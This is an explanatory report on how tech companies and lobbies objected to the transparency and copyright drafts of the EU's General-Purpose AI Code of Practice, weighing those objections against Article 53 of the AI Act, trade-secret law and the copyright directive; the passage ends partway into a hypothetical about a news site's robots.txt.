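# Industry objections to the transparency and copyright drafts of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

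## What was the Code of Practice, and who objected to its drafts?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that shows companies how to meet certain duties under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises GPAI companies, chose the experts and ran the process.

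The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists three chapters in the final text. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider, meaning every company that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk". The Transparency and Copyright chapters both rest on Article 53 of the Act, and most of the industry's objections to them are about what that article requires.

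### The duties in Article 53

Article 53(1), which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces in full, gives providers four duties:

- (a) Draw up technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents.
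- (b) Give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. It must let them understand what the model can and cannot do, and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum.
- (c) Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
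- (d) Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template that the AI Office provides.

Of these documents, only the training summary must be public. Duty (b) does not override the protection of trade secrets, and Article 53(7) requires authorities to keep any information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from duties (a) and (b) unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still comply with duties (c) and (d).

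The copyright duty relies on the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Training a model involves copying enormous numbers of works, which normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Under the directive's text and data mining exception, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. Opt-outs don't apply to scientific research, but the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that a commercial developer needs a licence if the rightsholder has opted out. For online content, the directive calls for machine-readable opt-outs but doesn't prescribe a format. The best-known candidate is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers may not fetch. Others exist, and much of the later argument was about which of them a provider has to honour.

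### What a code may do, and what it may not

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice "to contribute to the proper application" of the law. The codes should cover at least the duties in Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, those in Article 55. The article gives no one the power to create further duties. The European Commission accepts this limit in its questions and answers on the final Code, describing the Code as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". The tech lobby CCIA Europe also accepted it. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the lobby's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, treats the Act as the only relevant benchmark for the drafts.

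Both sides therefore agreed that a code may spell out a duty in the Act but may not add one. This principle is hard to apply because Article 53(1)(c) sets out the copyright policy requirement in a single sentence, so any useful code will contain instructions that are not in the Act. A measure's absence from the Act's wording doesn't settle whether it oversteps. That depends on whether the measure is a way of carrying out what the article already requires or a separate requirement.

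Providers don't have to sign the Code, but overreach in it still matters because signing has advantages. A provider that signs may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 53. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and enforcement focused on whether they keep to the Code. It also promised that, in the first year, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". CCIA Europe argued in a blog post that measures beyond the Act would leave signatories worse off than companies that refused to sign. That is a fair point about incentives, though its weight depends on how demanding the Commission proves to be with non-signatories.

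Signing the code also does not create a legal presumption that a provider conforms to the Act, whereas complying with a harmonised European standard does. A recital to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" (Council of the EU, 2026). Throughout the drafting, however, the Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union, a power that the Omnibus later removed. The Commission could also write its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies therefore had some reason in 2025 to think that the voluntary code might gain more legal force or be replaced by less negotiable rules.

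Several other texts surrounded the Code, and complaints about one of them often landed on another.

| Text | Author | Effect on providers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and annexes of the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding |
| Recitals of the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Guide the reading of the articles; create no duty alone |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Voluntary means of demonstrating compliance |
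| Template for the training summary | AI Office | Compulsory for duty (d), whether or not a provider signs the Code |
| Guidelines on GPAI models | Commission | Give the Commission's reading of who and what the rules cover |

Whether a rule appears in an article or a recital matters in practice. The first draft stated that the copyright duty applies wherever in the world the copying for training took place. That wording comes from recital 106, not Article 53(1)(c). CCIA Europe's blog post asked the experts to state explicitly that the Code has no extraterritorial scope, which would be in tension with a recital the legislators had adopted.

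Article 56 lists the level of detail in the training summary among the matters for a code to cover, but the AI Office drafted the template for that summary itself and gave participants until 31 January 2025 to comment on an outline. Objections to the training summary therefore concerned a compulsory document that the Code's drafters did not control.

### The drafts and their dates

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, and the experts then led four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Their vice-chairs were Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard.

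The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The drafters conceded that it was "light in detail" and that they had not had time to work out specific proposals. The second draft followed on 19 December. The third appeared on 11 March 2025, about a month late, and introduced the Model Documentation Form, a single form on which a provider records facts about its model. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the copyright section as keeping the core measures of the second draft in simpler form. Written comments closed on 30 March.

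The 2 May deadline passed without a Code. According to *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025), the companies attributed the delay to months of debate on matters outside the Act. By then the US government had joined the critics. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, followed later that month by the guidelines and the template. Article 53 began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers began a year later for new models and start in August 2027 for models already on the market.

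### The objectors and what they signed

CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was the most persistent critic. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. DOT Europe represents internet companies, many of which also belong to CCIA Europe, and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents makers of business software such as Microsoft. The national digital associations, including Bitkom in Germany, Numeum in France and NLdigital in the Netherlands, have a wider membership, with many firms that buy or adapt models but don't develop their own.

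Some providers also lobbied in their own names. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Microsoft and Google gave member states papers arguing mainly that the requirements went beyond the Act.

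Two joint statements followed the third draft. In April 2025, national associations and start-up groups issued *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, which called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step. The copy on the Czech Confederation of Industry's website lists fifteen signatories, but Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted twelve, so the list may have grown after release. The signatories complained of heavy reporting obligations and of legal uncertainty for companies that fine-tune other firms' models. The statement is weak evidence against the transparency and copyright drafts in particular, because it does not mention copyright or trade secrets, or identify any measure that lacked a basis in the Act.

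The second statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, is dated 26 May 2025 and is more specific than the first. Ten associations signed it, including CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, BSA and EuroISPA itself, which represents internet service providers. They listed requirements that they considered needlessly complex, burdensome and beyond the Act: compulsory third-party involvement in risk assessment, complex notification and reporting, an unclear impact on downstream providers, and "some copyright measures outside the scope of the AI Act". They did not say which copyright measures they meant.

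DOT Europe's own position was milder than its place among the objectors suggests. In March 2025 its policy director, Elias Papadopoulos, said that at first glance the third draft "has been somewhat improved", but that some provisions still went beyond the Act, as Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. His example was mandatory external risk assessment before and after a model's release, a measure in the safety section that did not apply to most providers. DOT Europe appears to have published no detailed case of its own against the copyright or transparency drafts, so its objection to the copyright part consists of its signature on the May statement. CCIA Europe was much more direct. Its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, told Kroet that "far-ranging obligations regarding copyright and transparency" would threaten trade secrets.

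Rightsholders objected that the same drafts were too weak. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, questioned whether no code would be better than this one, because the third draft committed companies only to "best efforts", whereas copyright law requires them to achieve a result.

### The quarrel over time and access

CCIA Europe objected to the procedure as well as the content. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a statement issued the day the second draft came out, the association protested that stakeholders had "only 10 days" to review the first draft, and that nobody could tell how the experts had dealt with hundreds of replies within two weeks. These figures are only partly accurate. The first draft appeared on Thursday 14 November and comments closed at noon on Thursday 28 November, which gave stakeholders fourteen calendar days, or ten working days counting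 the last morning. The experts then had three weeks, not two, before the second draft came out.

The complaint was still sound, because two weeks is little time for a 36-page legal text. People with opposing interests agreed. The European Writers' Council, for example, complained to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Much of the haste came from the Act's deadline.

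The association also accused the experts of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected, including different treatment for small and large developers. But Article 56 of the Act requires a code's performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in participants' size and capacity. The objection therefore applies only to differences that go beyond this requirement, such as the first draft's exemption of small and medium-sized firms from two of its copyright measures.

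On 30 April 2025, by contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting process. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The roughly 350 other organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on one another's. They could not unmute themselves in meetings, and sources told the two groups that these organisations never received minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft.

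*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any favouring and said that all participants had used the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025, which describes dedicated provider workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" and justifies them by saying that providers are the Code's main addressees. Article 56 provides a legal basis for the difference, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while other groups "may support the process".

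CCIA Europe replied that model providers were the primary subjects of the Code but made up only 5 percent of the 1,000 or so interest groups involved, Haeck reported. Google had made a similar complaint to the Commission in private that January. The campaigners, however, were concerned with direct access to the drafters, and a small group can have the best access even when it is heavily outnumbered in a plenary. It is harder to establish whether access changed the text. The investigators showed that several copyright commitments softened between the second and third drafts, after companies had lobbied against them. This fits their account, but would fit equally well if the experts had found the objections persuasive.

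In June 2025 the two groups took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, as Kroet (2025) describes in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while already working for the AI Office. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, considered such ties politically problematic but not automatically a conflict of interest.

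## Did the transparency drafts exceed the AI Act and expose trade secrets?

Google and Microsoft set out their transparency objections in enough detail to check against the Act. Both sent position papers to the German government, and Germany's federal lobbying register publishes such papers. According to the register, Google wrote to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025 and sent a one-page German version to members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, the same day (Google Germany, 2025). Microsoft sent papers to the economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April (Microsoft Deutschland, 2025). The February papers concern the second draft, and the April paper concerns the third.

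CCIA Europe's statement of March 2025 is harder to test because, in the remarks that Kroet quoted, Boniface de Champris blamed the third draft's copyright and transparency obligations for the threat to trade secrets without naming a particular one. He also criticised the draft's external risk assessments and lack of legal certainty, and saw only "limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor". Microsoft was more positive, and in its April paper welcomed the transparency section's "stronger alignment" with the Act.

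### The demands beside the annexes

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a provider must document for the authorities, including the number of data points, the computing power used in training and the model's energy consumption. Annex XII, the list for downstream providers, contains none of these but includes the architecture and the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training). Both lists are minimums, but a demand is easier to defend if it gives detail on a listed item.

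The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) listed its requirements in a long table, with ticks showing who would receive each item. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, March 2025) replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which has tick boxes, recommended word counts and separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), keeps the form but makes its use optional, although signatories must still document everything the form covers.

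| Item | What the drafts required | What the Act lists | Objection | What the final form kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from standard architecture | Second: from every provider. Third: only for systemic-risk models | Architecture (XI, XII), with a "detailed description" (XI) | Microsoft: trade secret | Item removed; a general description of about 20 words remains |
| Number of parameters | Second: total, and number active in use. Third: total to two significant figures, plus a size band | Number of parameters (XI, XII) | Google: too granular and a security risk; use bands | Two figures for the AI Office; a band for everyone else |
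| Training steps | Second: objective, method and reason for each stage. Third: general description of main stages | Methodologies, techniques, key design choices and their rationale (XI) | Microsoft: trade secret | General description, for authorities only |
| Number of data points | Second: size per data type and share from each source. Third: size to two significant figures | Number of data points (XI) | Microsoft: use ranges | Two figures for the AI Office; one for national authorities |
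| Synthetic data | Both: generation methods and the models used | Provenance, and how the provider obtained the data (XI) | Microsoft: beyond the Act; delete | Kept, for authorities only |
| Data licensing | Both: how the provider acquired rights to data it already held | Provenance, and how the provider obtained the data (XI) | Google: exposes licensing details | Kept for third-party data, unless the public summary covers it |
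| Energy use | Second: training energy, energy mix, emissions, hardware owners and locations. Third: training energy and method | Known or estimated energy consumption (XI) | Google: disproportionate and a security risk | Training energy and method, for authorities only |
| Inference compute | Both: computation for a sample task | Training compute; energy consumption "of the model" (XI) | Microsoft: beyond the Act | Kept, as part of energy consumption |

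Google's case is weakest on parameters and energy, because the legislators put both in Annex XI. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) described the disclosures as "disproportionate given the policy objective", which is largely an objection to the Act itself. Google had a stronger case against the additional details in the second draft, which also called for the number of parameters active when the model ran, the owner and location of the training hardware, its energy mix and the resulting emissions. Annex XI mentions none of these, and a data centre's location is obviously relevant to security.

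The third draft dropped all five and added the size bands Google had recommended, alongside a more precise figure. In the final form, downstream providers get only the band, such as "100B—500B". The Act's Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" for them, so the Code arguably requires less than the Act on this item.

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) argued that describing where a model's architecture departs from standard practice could reveal trade secrets, and asked the drafters to return to the Act's wording. This objection is legally weaker than it first appears, because that wording includes a "detailed description" of the architecture, and it would be odd for one to leave out the unusual parts. The commercial worry is much more convincing, since rivals would want to know about an original design. In April, Microsoft's *Key Considerations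 on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed describing how architectural choices affect the model's behaviour or capabilities instead. The final form omits the item altogether, and the additional documentation for systemic-risk models is now in the Safety and Security chapter.

The drafts stayed closer to the AI Act on training steps. Annex XI already requires the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for. Under the third draft, providers would give a general account of the main stages. Its sample answer describes a model trained first to predict the next word and then on human preferences, which would give a competitor no useful information. The final form doubled the recommended length to 400 words, but it also included a previously separate question on the relevance of different parameters.

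Microsoft wanted to delete the questions about synthetic data, which is material that an AI model generates for training. Asking how a provider generated its own data fits Annex XI, because generating data is one way it can be "obtained". Asking for the name of the generating model goes further and could expose an unreleased system. Google warned that the draft sought "specifics of data licensing agreements", but the transparency table asked only how the provider had acquired the rights, not for prices, contracts or terms.

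Microsoft's objection about unsuitable training data had more support in the Act's text. Annex XI covers measures to "detect" unsuitable sources, whereas under the third draft, providers were to describe how they "address" harmful content and the prevalence of personal data. The final form uses "detect", though it still gives illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data as examples.

Its objection to reporting inference compute, the computation a model performs when it answers a user, also has support in the Act's text. The second draft asked for this under point 2(d) of Annex XI, which covers the computational resources "used to train the model" and so gave no basis for the question. The third draft moved the question to the energy section, and a footnote in the final form explains why. Point 2(e) covers the energy consumption "of the model", which the drafters took to include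 energy spent in use. That energy depends on more than the model itself, so they asked only for the computation.

This reading is reasonable because point 2(e) lacks the words "used to train". Microsoft could reply that the introduction to the list refers to the "process for the development" of the model. Microsoft also warned in its February paper that readers might misinterpret the figures without a standard way to measure them. The final form doesn't solve that problem, because each provider chooses its own sample task and hardware. Article 53(5) lets the Commission prescribe measurement methods for both compute and energy.

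### Who would see the secrets?

*Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method could easily qualify, unlike a parameter count that the provider has already announced. The directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, so a collection of individually known facts can be a secret as a whole.

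The effect of disclosure on a trade secret depends on who receives the information. A document that the AI Office holds in confidence isn't generally known and can remain a trade secret. Disclosure to a downstream provider is riskier, because the provider may be a competitor or work with one. Publication ends secrecy. Google blurred these differences in its German version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, when it complained that the draft would have companies publish a sprawling list of information. If Google meant the documentation table, it was wrong, because those items were for authorities on request or for downstream providers, and the draft only encouraged companies to consider publishing them.

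The European Commission's text of Article 53 attaches a trade secret proviso to the duty to inform downstream providers, but not to the duty to document the model for authorities. A provider therefore cannot withhold an Annex XI item from the AI Office merely because it is secret, and has to rely on the confidentiality rules in Article 78, to which Article 53(7) refers.

The AI Act's Article 78 binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to confidentiality. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. Exceptions include criminal proceedings and exchanges with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. Under the Code, the documentation stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for particular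 items and states its legal basis and purpose. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

These rules address most of the trade secret objection to sharing information with the authorities. They don't fully address Google's security concern, because a legal duty of confidence doesn't prevent hacking. Less precise figures for national authorities and fewer requests reduce the damage a breach could do.

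It is less clear that the rules protect trade secrets disclosed to downstream providers. The third draft's form applied Article 78 to these providers by name. The final form names only the authorities, although another measure still makes disclosures to downstream providers subject to Articles 53(7) and 78. Article 78 binds those "involved in the application" of the Act, and it is uncertain whether that includes an ordinary business customer. The final form protects trade secrets more dependably by giving these customers no training steps, data counts, compute figures or energy figures.

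Oxford Law Blogs (2025) made the opposite criticism, that Article 78 protects companies too well. The post argues that the Act does not define "strictly necessary", that most procedures interpret the standard narrowly, and that companies can often obstruct a regulator merely by claiming confidentiality. A provider cannot refuse the AI Office information solely because it is secret, but could still dispute whether the Office needs a particular item.

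### What 14.7 trillion tokens would reveal

Under the third draft, providers would report the number of training data points to two significant figures. For a hypothetical model trained on 14.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the provider would report 1.5 × 10^13, so readers would know that the true figure was between 14.5 and 15.5 trillion. Microsoft's summary described this as reporting "exact numbers", though its detailed comments correctly mention two significant figures. Microsoft asked for a range instead but didn't propose a width. The range could be, for example, 10 to 20 trillion.

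Suppose also that the model has 100 billion parameters. A competitor with the two-figure report could work out that the provider used about 150 tokens per parameter, and so how it divided its computing budget between a larger model and more data. With the range, the competitor could only place the ratio between 100 and 200. Neither report shows which data the provider used, in what proportions or how it cleaned them, all of which would matter more to someone copying the model. A competitor would also see either figure only if it leaked, since data counts do not go to downstream providers under the final form.

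A regulator could use the same numbers to check a provider's honesty. For models of the usual design, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The true result here is about 8.8 × 10^24 operations. If both inputs were rounded to two significant figures, the regulator could place it between roughly 8.7 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24. With the token range, the regulator could only place it between about 6 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so the rounded figures would support a provider's claim to be below the threshold, while the range would neither support nor contradict it. The provider reports its training compute separately, but an independent check is valuable because the presumption of systemic risk depends on that number.

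The final form keeps two significant figures for the AI Office but gives national authorities only one. The national authorities would see 1 × 10^13, which could mean anything from 9.5 to just under 15 trillion tokens. This division is sensible because the AI Office supervises the model's provider.

On 10 July 2025 BSA (2025) welcomed "better protections of trade secrets and proprietary information" in the final Code but said some provisions still concerned it. It did not identify the improvements, but the coarser figures and the removal of the architecture question fit that description. The final Code also lets providers protect trade secrets when customers ask for information beyond the form. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), issued the same day, still called the burden on providers disproportionate.

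### Too little for the public

Civil society groups had the opposite complaint about the third draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, objected that providers had to disclose only "contact details" and that everything meaningful was optional. CAIDP was right about public disclosure under the transparency section, but not about what authorities and downstream providers would receive.

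COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) criticised the third draft for merely encouraging providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy, when the second draft had committed them to do so. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights in copyright, acknowledged that the Act contains only one public disclosure duty in this area, but argued that the Code could add others if they helped to apply the Act properly. A code may not add duties to the Act, so this argument faces the same difficulty as the measures companies objected to.

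The trade secret objection applies most strongly to the public summary of training content, which follows the Commission's compulsory template, not the Code. In its February paper, Google argued that the proposed template would jeopardise confidential business data and model security. It also said that providing some details was technically infeasible, such as the dates when a company had collected data for earlier models.

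The main dispute was over whether providers should have to name the websites they scraped. The AI Office's outline would have required them to disclose the top 10 percent of scraped domains and the "main/large" datasets. COMMUNIA reported that providers opposed naming any domains and wanted discretion over which datasets counted as large, while rightsholders and civil society wanted complete lists. A domain list could well be a trade secret under the Trade Secrets Directive even though each website is public, because the selection shows where a provider found useful material.

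The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July, kept the rule that providers list the top 10 percent of domains, measured by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. Providers must also name their crawlers and the large public datasets they used. If they trained on synthetic data from a general-purpose model already on the EU market, they must name that model, so they have to publish some of the information Microsoft wanted to remove from a confidential form.

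The Commission let providers withhold other details. They need to disclose only limited information about licensed data, and can describe other private datasets in general terms unless the use of those datasets is publicly known. They do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the size of each type of data by choosing one of three very broad ranges. The hypothetical provider would therefore publish far less about its 14.7 trillion tokens than it would give the AI Office. The Commission also accommodated Google's point about old records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

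*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what it describes as an exhaustive search. None came from a major provider, although many of those companies had released updated models and the duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since August 2025. The AI Office could not yet impose fines at that point.

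## Why did providers call the copyright duties unworkable, and were they right?

The copyright drafts covered how a provider crawls the web, checks the datasets it acquires and answers complaints, so a badly drafted measure could limit its training data. The first draft had three copyright measures, each with several sub-measures, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024). That draft, which the European Commission released in November 2024, already required providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a dataset. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had eleven copyright measures. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, who led the copyright work, cut them to six in the third draft and five in the final chapter.

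| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Adopt one and publish a summary | Adopt one; publishing a summary is optional | As in the third draft |
| Lawful access | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it | Don't circumvent paywalls or similar barriers | As in the third draft |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known ones | Reasonable efforts to avoid those that European courts or authorities recognise | Avoid those sites |
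| robots.txt | Obey | Obey, including later versions | Obey, including later versions shown to be workable |
| Other opt-outs | Best efforts, for any appropriate machine-readable means | Best efforts, for standardised or generally agreed protocols only | Obey standardised or generally agreed protocols |
| Information on crawlers | Publish | Reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain it | Publish, and notify rightsholders of updates |
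| Third-party datasets | Seek assurances and check them; otherwise examine samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent "overfitting"; ban infringing uses | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement; ban infringing uses, except for open-source models | Proportionate technical safeguards; ban infringing uses, or warn users of open-source models |
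| Complaints | Accept complaints about works used in training; small firms exempt | Accept complaints about breaches of the Code | Accept them and act on them within a reasonable time |

### Opt-outs that a crawler can read

A robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website. Each group of lines names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to mean all of them, and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. A compliant crawler downloads the file first, finds the group that applies to it and skips the forbidden pages. A newspaper can therefore disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and still allow a search engine's crawler. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it.

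Robots.txt also has limits for rightsholders. It controls web addresses, not works, so a songwriter can't use it to protect a copy of a song on somebody else's site. A coalition of creators and right holders objected to the second draft's preference for robots.txt in a letter to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, pointing out that neither the directive nor the AI Act limits opt-outs to one technology. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* reports the chair's answer that no other technical solution was in use on a large scale, so robots.txt was the only one that providers could fully commit to.

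Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* complained of "unworkable third-party opt-outs" without naming any. This probably referred to the second draft's Measure 2.7, under which signatories would make best efforts to honour other machine-readable opt-outs. The draft did not list these opt-outs, so a provider would have had to look for signals in page headers, image metadata and files that few publishers use, and decide which were "appropriate". Google was right to raise this engineering problem.

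But the underlying duty comes from the Act itself. Article 53(1)(c) already requires providers to have a policy for honouring opt-outs, and Article 4(3) of the copyright directive lets rightsholders opt out "in an appropriate manner". A code that covered only robots.txt would therefore have covered less than the Act does.

Google wanted "reasonable efforts" instead. Rightsholders replied that requiring only effort was already too low a standard, and they were right about what the directive requires. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* points out that a provider training in the EU could make its best efforts, miss a valid opt-out and still lose the protection of the exception.

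The third draft made the duty more practical by limiting it to protocols that came out of cross-industry standard-setting, or that rightsholders had widely adopted and all sides had generally agreed on in EU-level talks. The final Code kept a similar limit but removed "best efforts". Providers may prefer this to the second draft because a strict duty to follow a short, known list is easier to program than a softer duty to follow an open-ended one, although someone still has to produce the list.

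Microsoft's position on this point is unclear. Its April 2025 paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, recommended "removing limitations on how the opt-out can be expressed" to robots.txt and to any standards that emerge later. Taken literally, this means Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise more kinds of opt-out. If the wording is a drafting slip, Microsoft wanted to limit opt-outs to robots.txt and later standards. The second reading fits a provider's interests better, but the paper's detailed section doesn't discuss the subject.

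### Lawful access and the burden of proof

Microsoft's earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asked the drafters to delete Measure 2.3, on third-party datasets, and Measure 2.4, on lawful access, arguing that they would reverse the burden of proof by making providers prove their own compliance.

This objection is unpersuasive as a point about copyright law, because a party that relies on an exception, such as the one for text and data mining, normally has to show that it meets the conditions. The purpose of the Code is also to let signatories demonstrate compliance to the AI Office. The two measures concerned the records they would use to do that, and did not set rules of evidence for lawsuits.

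Microsoft had a better argument based on the wording of Article 53(1)(c), which requires a policy. A provider can have a sound policy and still copy something unlawfully by mistake, and copyright courts can deal with the mistake. Checking every source for lawful access would be a heavy burden if the AI Office expected proof for each work, but Measure 2.4 called only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" and documentation of the steps taken.

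The coalition that wrote to Virkkunen objected to the same words for the opposite reason. Lawful access is a condition of the exception, so the coalition thought a promise to make efforts weakened the legal requirement. COMMUNIA reported that rightsholders, providers and civil society groups all questioned whether the measure fitted the directive. COMMUNIA itself argued that a provider might satisfy the condition just by not using illegal means, and that only the Court of Justice could define it.

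The drafters replaced the measure with two narrower instructions, to leave paywalls intact and to avoid recognised piracy sites. Rightsholders were not satisfied, and Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a response from a Swedish rightsholders' group, warned that AI companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. The measure did have this gap, but scraping such a site could still infringe copyright because the draft left copyright law unchanged.

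In March 2025 a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders issued a *Joint statement on the third draft*, which concluded: "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." They objected to the draft's repeated use of "reasonable efforts", to its optional treatment of opt-outs other than robots.txt, and to a complaints process with no duty to resolve complaints. They exaggerated in claiming that the draft had entirely removed transparency about opt-outs. Providers no longer had to publish the information, as Taylor Wessing's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but still had to take reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain it.

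The final Code partly addressed these objections. It restored publication and removed "reasonable efforts" from the piracy measure. It also describes the two crawling instructions as steps to "help ensure" lawful access, rather than "ensure" it as in the third draft, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that following them is enough.

### Datasets, liability and the limits of crawling

Google also said the second draft's due diligence requirements for datasets were unclear. For private datasets, signatories would ask the supplier for assurances on copyright status, lawful access and the limits of the exceptions, then check whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, which the draft expected mainly with public datasets, signatories would assess the dataset's description and random samples. The draft ruled out a work-by-work check.

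Google was right that this left a lot unspecified. The draft gave no sample size and did not explain what a provider should do after finding infringing works. A provider can also learn little about licences from a sample of web pages, because copyright in the EU arises without registration and there is no complete index of protected works. But the measure already used the "reasonable" standard that Google requested in its paper, so Google's amendment would have changed very little.

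The third draft reduced the check to whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. A provider only had to make reasonable efforts to find out, and had no stated duty to reject the dataset if the crawlers had not complied. The final Code dropped this vague requirement but added that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped, so providers kept the legal risk.

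The same is true of Google's warning about liability. Signing the Code neither makes a provider liable for infringement nor protects it from liability. The final text makes signatories responsible for verifying that their measures comply with each member state's copyright law before they copy anything there. Providers could fairly complain that a document meant to give legal certainty left them to answer the hardest question. Rightsholders, however, had feared that "flimsy warranties" from dataset suppliers would wrongly clear providers of liability.

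COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* criticised the narrowing because the third draft's main measures applied to web crawling, whereas Article 53(1)(c) covers copyright compliance however a provider obtains its data. It gave the example of Meta using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download book collections that included many pirated books. The measure on piracy sites would not have applied, because BitTorrent isn't web crawling. The criticism is even stronger against the final Code, which has no dataset measure.

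### A news site that gives two answers

Suppose a news site's robots.txt allows every crawler, but its written terms forbid using its articles for AI training. The articles are free to read, so a crawler doesn't bypass a paywall.

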